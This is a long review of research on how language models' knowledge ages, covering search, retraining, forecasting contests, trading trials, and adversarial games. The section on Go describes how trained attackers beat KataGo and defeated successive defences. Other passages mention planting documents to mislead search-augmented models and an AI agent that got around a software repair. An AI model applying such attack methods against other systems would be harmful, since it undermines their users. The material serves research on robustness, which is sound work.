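In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained one language model on articles up to September 2017 and an identical one on the same amount of text, including articles from 2018 and 2019. They tested both on other articles from 2018 and 2019. The second model served as a control, since some months' articles are harder to predict for reasons unrelated to the model's age. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −log P over the words of the text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain as if choosing among 20 equally likely words. The first model's perplexity was 6 to 16 percent higher than the second's, depending on the collection of articles, and the gap grew with each month.

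Those models had 287 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Later tests mostly put questions to finished chatbots, often with web search, and count correct answers. The basic effect has survived, at least in small models. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate model on each year of three collections of web text that begin in 2013. They then calculated

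ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

where L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on text from year s. This excess loss grew smoothly with the number of years between s and t. It was also larger for models that had to predict later text than for models that had to predict earlier text.

Without a control, a change in scores is hard to interpret, because questions from some years are harder. Thomas and colleagues also ran two GPT-5.6 models on questions sorted by year. Scores fell over the years on a test about scientific citations and rose on a test about news. Both tests end before 2026, and the training data of at least one of the two models runs into February 2026, so neither trend measures what happens after a cutoff. Recent scores predict future scores best, which is useful for choosing a model. Across 19 open models and 12 datasets, predicting the next year's score from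 only the latest year's score cut the average error by about a third, compared with averaging all past years.

The design has two limits that no control removes. The people who wrote the later articles were not trying to mislead a model, so the tests measure only ordinary drift. The tests also count every wrong answer equally, so a model loses one point whether it gives a footballer's old club or a hospital's old address. The score does not measure whether the answers would have helped a reader make a better decision.

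### Questions made from daily news

Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, automated question writing. Their software picks six articles a day from American news outlets and has a language model write true-or-false and multiple-choice questions that nobody could have answered with certainty before the article appeared. One question is about the starting price of a new phone. The process produced 31,510 questions for 2020 to 2024. Over that period, the average accuracy of eight models fell from 64.7 to 50.7 percent on true-or-false questions, where guessing gives 50 percent, and from 58.3 to 51.7 percent on multiple choice, where guessing gives 25 percent.

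These averages need careful interpretation because some drop at a model's cutoff is inevitable. Questions about earlier events test the model's memory, while questions about later ones require a forecast. Unlike in live forecasting contests, however, those later events had already happened when the researchers ran the test. Dai and colleagues also counted refusals as errors, and one model, Mixtral-8x7B, refused so often that its true-or-false score fell to 36 percent, well below guessing. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

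More surprisingly, accuracy began to fall before the cutoff. Dai and colleagues suggest that training data contain relatively little about the most recent events, which makes sense because people go on writing about an event for years. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) similarly found that accuracy on medical guidelines fell roughly in a straight line as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that several models have more than one partial cutoff, possibly because developers add knowledge at different stages of training. A model's knowledge is therefore likely to be thin for some time before its official cutoff.

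*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of questions about law, describes earlier experiments in which newer models were more capable than older ones but often lost accuracy faster on later material. This may be partly because a model that does little better than guessing has little accuracy to lose.

### What goes out of date and what lasts

Lazaridou and colleagues found that their older model's performance worsened fastest on proper nouns and numbers, and faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics. It had particular trouble with words that had recently become common, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning in England. Even in 2021, however, models could pick up a new name from context. The average perplexity on these newly common words was about 695 the first time one appeared in an article but 76 the second time, if the first was still in the model's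 input.

General abilities last much longer. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) used 114 monthly snapshots of the web, from May 2013 to July 2024. A model trained only on the first snapshot scored 48.5 on a set of 22 tests of general knowledge and language understanding. A model trained on all the months scored 50.6, but it was also trained on about twice as much text, so being eleven years out of date lowered the score on these tests by at most 2.1 points. The models were small and the tests fairly basic, so the result may not extend to expert work.

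Knowledge can age at different rates within a single profession. Li and colleagues found that web text from before 2016 was the most useful for answering mathematics questions, but old text was harmful for questions about PyTorch, a programming library first released in 2016. A changed fact is a case of concept shift because the same question now has a different answer, which has not happened with the rules of algebra.

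Models sometimes score lower on problems from after their training cutoff because they can't rely on memorized answers. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) tested models on repairing crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. A model's repairs were more often nearly identical to the developers' fixes when those fixes predated its cutoff. The model may have seen those fixes in training, which would inflate its scores on older bugs and make its scores on newer ones look like a decline in skill.

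### Changes in what users ask

The questions people ask a model also change over time, which is a case of covariate shift. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied prompts that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They fine-tuned one copy of each small open model on prompts up to a certain month and another copy on prompts up to a later month. Both copies answered new prompts from the later month, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

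| What differed between training and use | Older or outside model lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Location | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The paper's headline figure, a "73% average loss", is the share of these comparisons that the disadvantaged model lost, averaged over all three rows, not a fall in accuracy. Time alone had a modest effect, though it grew with the delay. Whether the model had learned from the same kind of people mattered far more. Later prompts tended to be longer and to give more detailed instructions, while heavy users often reused the same template. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and those in the lower two rows learned from only 5,000 to 10,000 prompts each. Large general-purpose models have been trained on much more varied requests and would probably be less affected.

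### How much searching recovers

Web search restores most of the accuracy that models lose on simple facts that changed after training. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, such as the name of a company's chief executive. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, answered 23 percent of direct questions correctly from memory and 93.5 percent with its own search tool, not counting cases where it declined to answer.

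Many of the remaining errors occur when a model does not open the pages it finds. Luna answered from the short extracts on the results page in more than half of its searches. In one case it wrongly confirmed that Alex Chriss was the head of PayPal, five months after Enrique Lores had taken over, and cited an old article on PayPal's own site. Walters and colleagues then gave seven model set-ups the same search results. Answers were out of date 6.4 percent of the time when the model opened no page, and 1.3 percent when it opened and cited one.

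That difference could arise because models skip reading on certain kinds of question, but a further experiment suggests that reading itself helps. When Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, had to find the right page itself, it endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport. When the researchers put the same page directly into its input, it endorsed none. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, still endorsed 8 of 49 with the page in its input. When Qwen3-8B failed on a related task, a player's new club ranked above the old one partway through the model's layers, but the old club ranked higher in the last layers.

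Search helps less when the answer requires reasoning about several pages. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests models on harder questions about changing facts.

| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% |
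| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.8% | 16.0% |

These percentages are a poor guide to everyday use, because experts had rewritten the hardest questions until the leading models of the time failed them. When the two best models failed, they had usually found the page they needed but went wrong because other pages disagreed with it. Always trusting the newest page would not solve this. For example, if someone asks who has won the most Grammys for Album of the Year, counting sound engineers, a 2026 page that names Taylor Swift as the artist with the most wins is newer than the right page but answers a different question. If pages can mislead a model this way by accident, someone could do it deliberately by planting documents for the model to find.

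### What further training costs

Developers can also update the model by training it on newer text. The main danger is that learning new facts can make the model forget old ones. Li and colleagues countered this by mixing each month's text with an equal amount from earlier months. On general web text, the resulting model roughly matched a series of models trained from scratch every two years, and needed 2.6 times less computation. The same mixture made the model worse on fast-changing subjects such as PyTorch.

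Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, updated six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on Dai and colleagues' news questions. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1, averaged so that rare answers counted as much as common ones. On questions from after the cutoff, scores rose by an average of 0.043. Llama 3.2 3B rose from 0.484 to 0.540, which closed the gap with its score of about 0.53 on older questions. A smaller model in the same family got slightly worse.

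The work needed only a single machine with eight graphics processors, and for most models a carefully filtered set of 6 billion tokens did as well as a broader set nearly seven times as large. Average scores on general tests moved by less than 0.01, but many individual answers changed. For every five correct answers a model gained, it lost about three that it had previously got right. An organisation that updates a model this way would need to recheck the model's answers on the facts it depends on, including facts that have not changed.

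### Whether a model notices that its knowledge is old

Search and newer knowledge help only if the model uses them. Models often assume the wrong date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) found that, after instruction tuning, models behave as if the current year were within about a year of their training cutoff. Models can also misreport how recent their knowledge is. *LLMLagBench* found that some models state a cutoff that is too early and also invent events from long after their real cutoff.

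The clearest test uses Vietnam's merger of its 63 provinces into 34 on 1 July 2025. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, asked 67 models which province various old addresses are in. At least 20 of the models had learned of the reform, in that they usually gave the new province when the question mentioned it. Yet 14 of those 20, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, gave only the new province for at most 11 percent of questions that mentioned neither the reform nor a date. When the question began with "as of" and a recent month, six of the 20 got every answer right.

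Someone who asks about an old address may want the old province. Phan and Nguyen checked this by asking about wards under their new names. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then named the new province first in at least 85 percent of answers, so for these models the wording probably explains much of the result. It does not explain why a DeepSeek model still gave the old province for 82 percent of the new names that had also existed before the reform. The models also differed in how often they left out the new province. Fable 5.1 mentioned it in 86 percent of its answers to the plain questions, usually after the old one, which at least alerts a careful reader.

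Where the date appears matters a great deal. Developers often put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. With the date there and step-by-step reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68 to 100 percent of answers. Phan and Nguyen also offered six models a tool for looking up the date, again without reasoning, and five never used it. With reasoning switched on and the date in the question itself, seven of eight models never gave the old province alone. But a date in the question can also cause new mistakes. For wards whose province the reform had left unchanged, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 began to name a neighbouring province, and their accuracy fell by about 20 points.

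## Live forecasting contests and trading trials

A model with all the latest facts may still be bad at predicting what happens next. The quickest way to check is a backtest, in which researchers ask the model about past events, give it only information from before those events, and score its forecasts. However, the model's training data may already contain the answers. A live test avoids this problem because researchers record the forecasts before the events happen, but it can take months.

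### How answers leak into backtests

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways later information can get into a backtest. One is through the training data, because a developer's stated cutoff is a warning to users and does not guarantee that the model knows nothing newer. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They could not rule out a lucky guess, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit.

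Date-limited searches can also leak later information. A search limited to January to September 2024 returned a page supposedly from 14 January that mentioned Nihon Hidankyo's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. Even when pages are dated correctly, their ranking can reveal later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to the time before December 2018 put the Wuhan Institute of Virology near the top, probably because the ranking software reflected interest that began with the pandemic.

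The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If a researcher uses this question in a 2025 backtest, the answer must be "no", because a "yes" could not be confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. Paleka and colleagues found that, for reasons like this, at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one dataset and 10 percent in another could be answered without forecasting.

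Paleka and colleagues also criticise the news questions by Dai and colleagues, described in the previous section. One question is whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask before a body was found. Even weak classifiers exceeded 80 percent accuracy on the true-or-false questions by exploiting such shortcuts. This makes the absolute scores hard to interpret, although it does not obviously explain why the scores fell over time. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that leaks raised the scores in published studies.

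In finance the same problem is called look-ahead bias. ThinkAdvisor (2026) points out that today's models have already learned how markets moved in March 2020. In a backtest, such a model can sell before that month's crash and buy at the bottom. Even slight recall would be enough to produce impressive results. If a share rises or falls by 1 percent each day, a model with no forecasting ability that recalls the right direction on just 55 percent of days gains an average of 0.1 percent a day, or about 29 percent a year before costs.

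Removing later documents from the model's input does not solve this, because knowledge of later events is in its parameters. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model given a 2021 statement by the US Federal Reserve. The model may predict that inflation will rise based on what it learned in training rather than the statement's wording. Revisions to old financial data can also make a backtest misleading. Enron drastically revised its 1998 to 2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the original figures. A model could therefore avoid Enron shares in a backtest by using numbers that no investor had at the time.

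### The Brier score

Most forecasting contests ask for probabilities and score them with some version of the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. For example, a forecaster might give an 80 percent chance that a ceasefire will hold and a 30 percent chance that a minister will resign. If both happen, the forecasts score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. The average is 0.265, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time.

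If the true chance of an event is b, the expected score is

(p − b)² + b(1 − b)

Forecasters can remove the first part by giving the true probability, so honest forecasts score best on average. Removing the second part requires better information about the event. The second part is 0.25 for a coin toss but only 0.0475 for an event with a 5 percent chance.

Under squared-error scoring, where lower is better, mistakes about rare events have little effect on a forecaster's score. Someone who puts a 10 percent risk of invasion at 1 percent adds an average of 0.09², or 0.0081, to their score on that question, however much harm the mistake might do to a government. Paleka and colleagues imagine a contest in which half the questions are coin tosses and half concern events with a 5 percent chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no insight into the coin tosses scores about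 0.125. Another forecaster who has no special knowledge of the rare events, but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin tosses, wins with about 0.10.

Contests can also reward gambling. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a forecaster answering dozens of questions about 2025 could have treated one candidate's victory as certain. This would have ruined their score if the other candidate had won, but it gave them a better chance of finishing first than honest probabilities did. The top score among hundreds of entries is therefore likely to overstate the winner's forecasting skill.

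### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasts about events that have not yet happened. Each round has 500 questions. Software generates half of them from databases on subjects such as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts. The other half come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket, where people buy contracts that pay out if an event occurs, so the price serves as a probability. The human standard is a set of forecasts made on 21 July 2024 by 39 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments.

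The median public forecast initially ranked second, behind the superforecasters and ahead of every model. A year later it ranked 22nd, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The best model at that point was GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that the best AI systems had probably caught up with the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks questions into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a p-value of 0.41 for the difference between Cassi and the superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in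 the same direction, 41 percent of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were 0.14 to 0.16. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but do not prove it.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared steadily improving models with a two-year-old record of people who worked largely alone, although superforecasters normally discuss and update their forecasts. The people and the latest models also answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for the questions' difficulty. The institute accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

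Forecasters on ForecastBench see the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how much this information adds to a forecaster's score on ForecastBench's index, which is (1 − √B) × 100, where B is the Brier score adjusted for difficulty. An uninformed guess of 50 percent scores about 50.

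| Forecaster, August 2026 | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| The institute's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The institute's baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who repeats the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (2024 forecasts) | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the baseline models were barely better than guesswork. When they had the price, departing from it made their forecasts less accurate on average. These models lacked the search tools and other software of systems like Cassi, so their results are weak evidence of how well the leading systems would do without the price. The results do show that a high score on market questions can come mostly from the market price, which is not available to someone who needs advice on a question that nobody trades.

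Dominus also tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the price they had seen. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after a correction for multiple tests. Without the correction, Cassi and the superforecasters both beat the price (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus argues that omitting it is fair for these two because others had singled them out before the analysis, but the superforecasters' result is based on only 57 questions.

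### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments between AI systems, or "bots", and its Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their records. It hides the Pros' forecasts, so the bots cannot copy them. The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots, 111 of them from outside developers, and 297 scored questions about events from January to May, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver. Ten Pros answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus then compared a team of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on the other questions, with the team of Pros. For an event that happens, the score is

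100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a score of −20 means the bots gave the event about 18 percent less probability than the Pros did.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
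| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap had shrunk to −0.26 by summer 2026. The p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so the bots could be slightly ahead or somewhat behind.

In the individual rankings for summer, four Pros still finished ahead of every bot, but Pros took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Individual rankings are less reliable than the team comparison because luck affects them more. According to a simulation cited in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), a forecaster with substantial random errors would beat a perfect one 24 percent of the time over 50 questions.

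The software around the model matters as well as the model. In spring, Metaculus gave many models the same simple prompt. GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort did best of those models but came 18th in the tournament overall. Of the ten best outside entrants who answered a survey, nine used GPT-5.4, often within systems that did much more research. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimated in November that general-purpose models were about six months behind the specialised systems.

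Bots also do well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. On 20 August 2026, they held five of the top ten places in the unfinished summer contest, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compares these placings to exhibition matches and does not treat them as proof that bots and people are equally good forecasters, despite working with Preseen, a company that builds such bots.

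These are strong results under ordinary drift, since the events were still in the future and the bots had to find current information. However, the contests involve almost no adversarial adaptation, because the people whose behavior is being forecast, such as Tesla's customers, do not change their plans to make a forecast wrong. Most questions also resolve within months, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts for the next five years.

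### Long records and rare events

Models caught up first on questions with a long statistical record. They matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench's database questions in May 2026, and by July 17 entries were ahead on a preliminary ranking that uses only such questions. These questions suit a machine because it can look up hundreds of earlier cases and calculate how often something happened. On market questions, only Cassi and one anonymous entry had passed the superforecasters.

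The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions a better test of judgment because they often concern events without close precedents. But forecasters can largely answer some of these questions with a good database. Good Judgment's examples include whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

Questions about war show the problem most clearly. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, of which 3,353 concern security and defence. All but 133 of those come from ACLED, a conflict database, and follow a few templates, such as whether the number of violent events in a region will increase. A high score on these questions shows that a model can extrapolate from records of past violence, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can foresee a war between countries that have been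 at peace for decades.

Better evidence is also very hard to collect. If 20 possible wars each have an independent 5 percent chance of starting this year, there is a 36 percent chance that none of them starts. If none does, a forecaster who put every risk at 1 percent gets a better score than one who correctly said 5 percent. It takes many such questions, over many years, to tell the two apart, and by then developers will have replaced the model several times.

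US Federal Reserve decisions, which have a long record and an active market, provide a partial test. The Financial Times tested an AI system on decisions from November 2024 onwards and found that it only matched the market. Good Judgment, describing the test, adds that the system's output described heavy reliance on market-based forecasts. An adviser that follows the market will tend to share its mistakes. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters kept the probability of a cut at 100 percent, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system at one point fell below 90. The superforecasters' advantage over a 90 percent forecast was only 0.01 on the Brier score, and a single correct call is weak evidence of greater skill.

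Past rates of progress in AI have been a poor guide to later progress. Alexander reports that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI then solved one. One such surprise would not be remarkable, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that the forecasters relied too much on the past. Human and AI forecasters both made this mistake, so it is no reason to prefer one over the other.

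Decision-makers also need to know what will happen if they act. Alexander says that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on such conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Even a correct answer can mislead, because it may not show what causes the outcome. An opposition party, for example, may be more likely to win an election when the economy is already bad, so a forecast of hard times after its victory does not mean that the party will cause them. To test whether models confuse causes with warning signs, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game that is much simpler than a real country, though it lets researchers reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

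### Trading against people who react

In financial markets, forecasters also face opponents who trade on the same patterns. If a share tends to rise every Friday, traders who notice will buy it on Thursday, which raises Thursday's price and leaves less of a rise for Friday. Once enough people know the pattern, trading on it is no longer profitable after costs. Traders therefore need to know something the price does not already reflect, and must keep finding new information as competitors discover what they know.

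A small trading trial only partly reproduces an adversarial environment. The test is hard because competing traders have already removed most easy profits. But nobody is likely to study and exploit a model that trades a $10,000 account, the way an enemy might study one that advises an army. If an investment fund used the same model to manage billions of dollars, its trades would move prices, and other traders would have a reason to anticipate them.

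The best-known trial is Alpha Arena, which the research lab Nof1 ran for just over two weeks, ending on 3 November 2025. Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each and the same instructions, and the models traded cryptocurrencies without human help. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists their final balances.

| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
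| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Holding cash would have beaten four of the six models. An equal investment in all six would have lost about 30 percent. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss slightly higher, at 63 percent, and notes that Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini bet on falling prices more often than the others.

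Luck could easily explain who won. If six traders had no skill and their accounts rose or fell by about 5 percent on a typical day, chance alone would give their 16-day returns a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points (5 × √16), and the best of the six would finish about 25 percent up on average. Qwen's 22 percent gain is close to that. The heavy losses are somewhat better evidence that these models traded badly, but all six traded in the same market over the same two weeks, so several of them may have lost on the same few price movements.

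*LiveTradeBench* (2025) had 21 models divide money among several assets for 50 days, using live prices and news. Models with high scores on LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes between chatbot answers, did not necessarily earn more, so general reputation is not a reliable basis for choosing a trading model. Some models adjusted their decisions usefully in response to new information. However, 50 days is too short to establish which of the 21 was best.

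HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*, published on 14 July 2026, describes a newer trial in which AI agents traded currencies in live markets. Results ranged from a gain of 9.9 percent for Alibaba's Qwen to a loss of 15.1 percent for DeepSeek. Holding cash would again have beaten some of the models. HKU Business School found that more frequent trading and greater risk did not reliably bring higher returns. Qwen also won Alpha Arena, but DeepSeek came second there, and with so few entrants it would not be very surprising for one company's models to win both contests by luck.

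Repeating a trial would help separate skill from luck, but no one can rerun the same two weeks of a market. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) reports that a single model can also make drastically different trades from one run to the next, even on settings meant to remove randomness. Researchers could average out this variation by running many copies of each model at once, but every copy would still be trading in the same market.

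Luck in market returns averages out only over time. Suppose a model beats a simple benchmark by an average of 10 percentage points a year, which would be an excellent result, and its yearly lead has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. After 50 trading days, its expected lead is 2 percentage points with a standard deviation of 9, so it would still be behind the benchmark about 41 percent of the time. It would take around 16 years to establish the model's skill at the usual standard of statistical significance.

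## Experiments with opponents: games and planted documents

In the trading trials, nobody was trying to beat a particular model, and nobody could rerun the same two weeks. In a laboratory, researchers can train an opponent only to beat one system and repeat the contest a thousand times. The cleanest experiments of this kind use Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. Go programs are not language models, but the best are far stronger than any human, so general weakness at the game cannot explain their losses.

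### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and its search looks ahead through possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but not inspect its parameters. The first attacker won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, although its training took only 0.13 percent as much computing as KataGo's. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. A simple rule about when KataGo could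 pass stopped this, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the protected version.

The researchers then trained a new attacker against the protected version. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The same attacker also beat the version of KataGo without the passing rule.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
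| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

More search helps, but not enough to be a practical defence. KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, and at 10 million visits each move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer.

The attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, and it wins only because it learned to exploit one weakness in one kind of opponent. KataGo's estimates of its own chance of winning gave no useful warning. They typically stayed above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before KataGo lost the ring. An adviser that failed in this way would express high confidence when its user needed a warning.

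Once somebody had found the weakness, other people could exploit it easily. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from records of the attacker's games. Playing online without computer help, the expert won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other players have since used the trick against several other leading programs. KataGo had produced excellent results for years, and enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them.

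### Three defences and the attacks that followed

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions in which the ring trap was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 of its games against a version of KataGo using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved program. The retrained attacker used a slightly different ring and won 47 percent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

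In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence with more than twice as much of the special practice, and they also tested two other defences. They judged each defence by training new attackers against it.

| Defence | KataGo's visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on trap positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
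| Practice on trap positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

In the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker, trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated the cycle nine times. The final KataGo beat every earlier attacker, but the ninth attacker, trained with 26 percent as much computing as the defender, still won 42 percent of games. A separate attacker that had never played the intermediate versions won 81 percent of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096. So the defence made attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched more.

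The third defence tested whether KataGo misjudges large rings because its network builds its evaluation of the board from small neighbouring patches. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players but had the same weakness.

Stopping a known attack takes little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defences. But a defender has to stop every variation of an attack, because an attacker needs only one that works. People easily see that the variations are all the same trick, and they can explain to a novice how to avoid it. The defended programs seem to have learned particular examples of the trap but not the general idea. Tseng and colleagues think that practice against many more attacks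 might eventually succeed. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still listed these exploits among the imperfections of Go programs, although it did not test whether they still worked.

### From Go to language models

The Go results show that a system can have superb average performance without being hard to beat deliberately. This matters for language models because opponents can often practise against them too, since anyone can download an open model and most commercial models are for sale. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could develop an attack on an open system and transfer it to a closed one. In their own tests, the transfer was weak without human help. The attacker trained against KataGo won 6.1 percent of games against one other superhuman program and 3.5 percent against another.

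This specific weakness may not carry over to language models. Tseng and colleagues suspect it comes from self-play, because a program that practises only against itself rarely meets strategies it would not use. Language models, by contrast, learn from the writing of millions of people, including many descriptions of traps and frauds. But a language model may have to read anything an opponent writes, while a Go opponent can only place a stone or pass. Tseng and colleagues expect open-ended uses to be harder to protect than Go, which is a reasonable inference, though their experiments did not measure it.

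*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes a closer parallel from cybersecurity, in which AI agents attacked software and other agents repaired it. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. In one round, a test confirmed that the repair had stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the repair and found a way around it. The rounds came from continuing sessions, so they are not independent trials, and flaws in software differ from flaws in advice. The pattern is still the same as in Go, where a repair works until the opponent responds to it.

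### Language models in repeated games

Experiments with language models usually use much simpler games, in which each player chooses between two options and sees what the other chose. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues ran 1,224 ten-round games among GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2. These models are all now several generations old. GPT-4 did best, with 85 percent of the points it could have earned under ideal conditions. It earned 99 percent in games where both players want the same outcome, and only 80 percent where they gain by matching each other but prefer different options.

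In one such game, a couple chooses between football and ballet. If both choose football, the first player gets 10 points and the second gets 7. If both choose ballet, the scores are reversed, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. People who play this repeatedly often take turns. The researchers gave GPT-4 the role of the player who preferred football and paired it with a simple program that alternated between the two options. GPT-4 chose football every time, so it scored in only five of the ten rounds and earned 50 points. Following the pattern would have earned it 85.

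In the 2023 version of the study by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly predicted its partner's next move from round 5 onward when asked, but it did not use these predictions to choose its own moves. When the researchers asked for a prediction before each choice, GPT-4 began to alternate from round 6. The same prompt helped it coordinate with human players. A model's ability to forecast an opponent is therefore weak evidence that it will use the forecast in its recommendations, though newer models that reason before answering may make this mistake less often.

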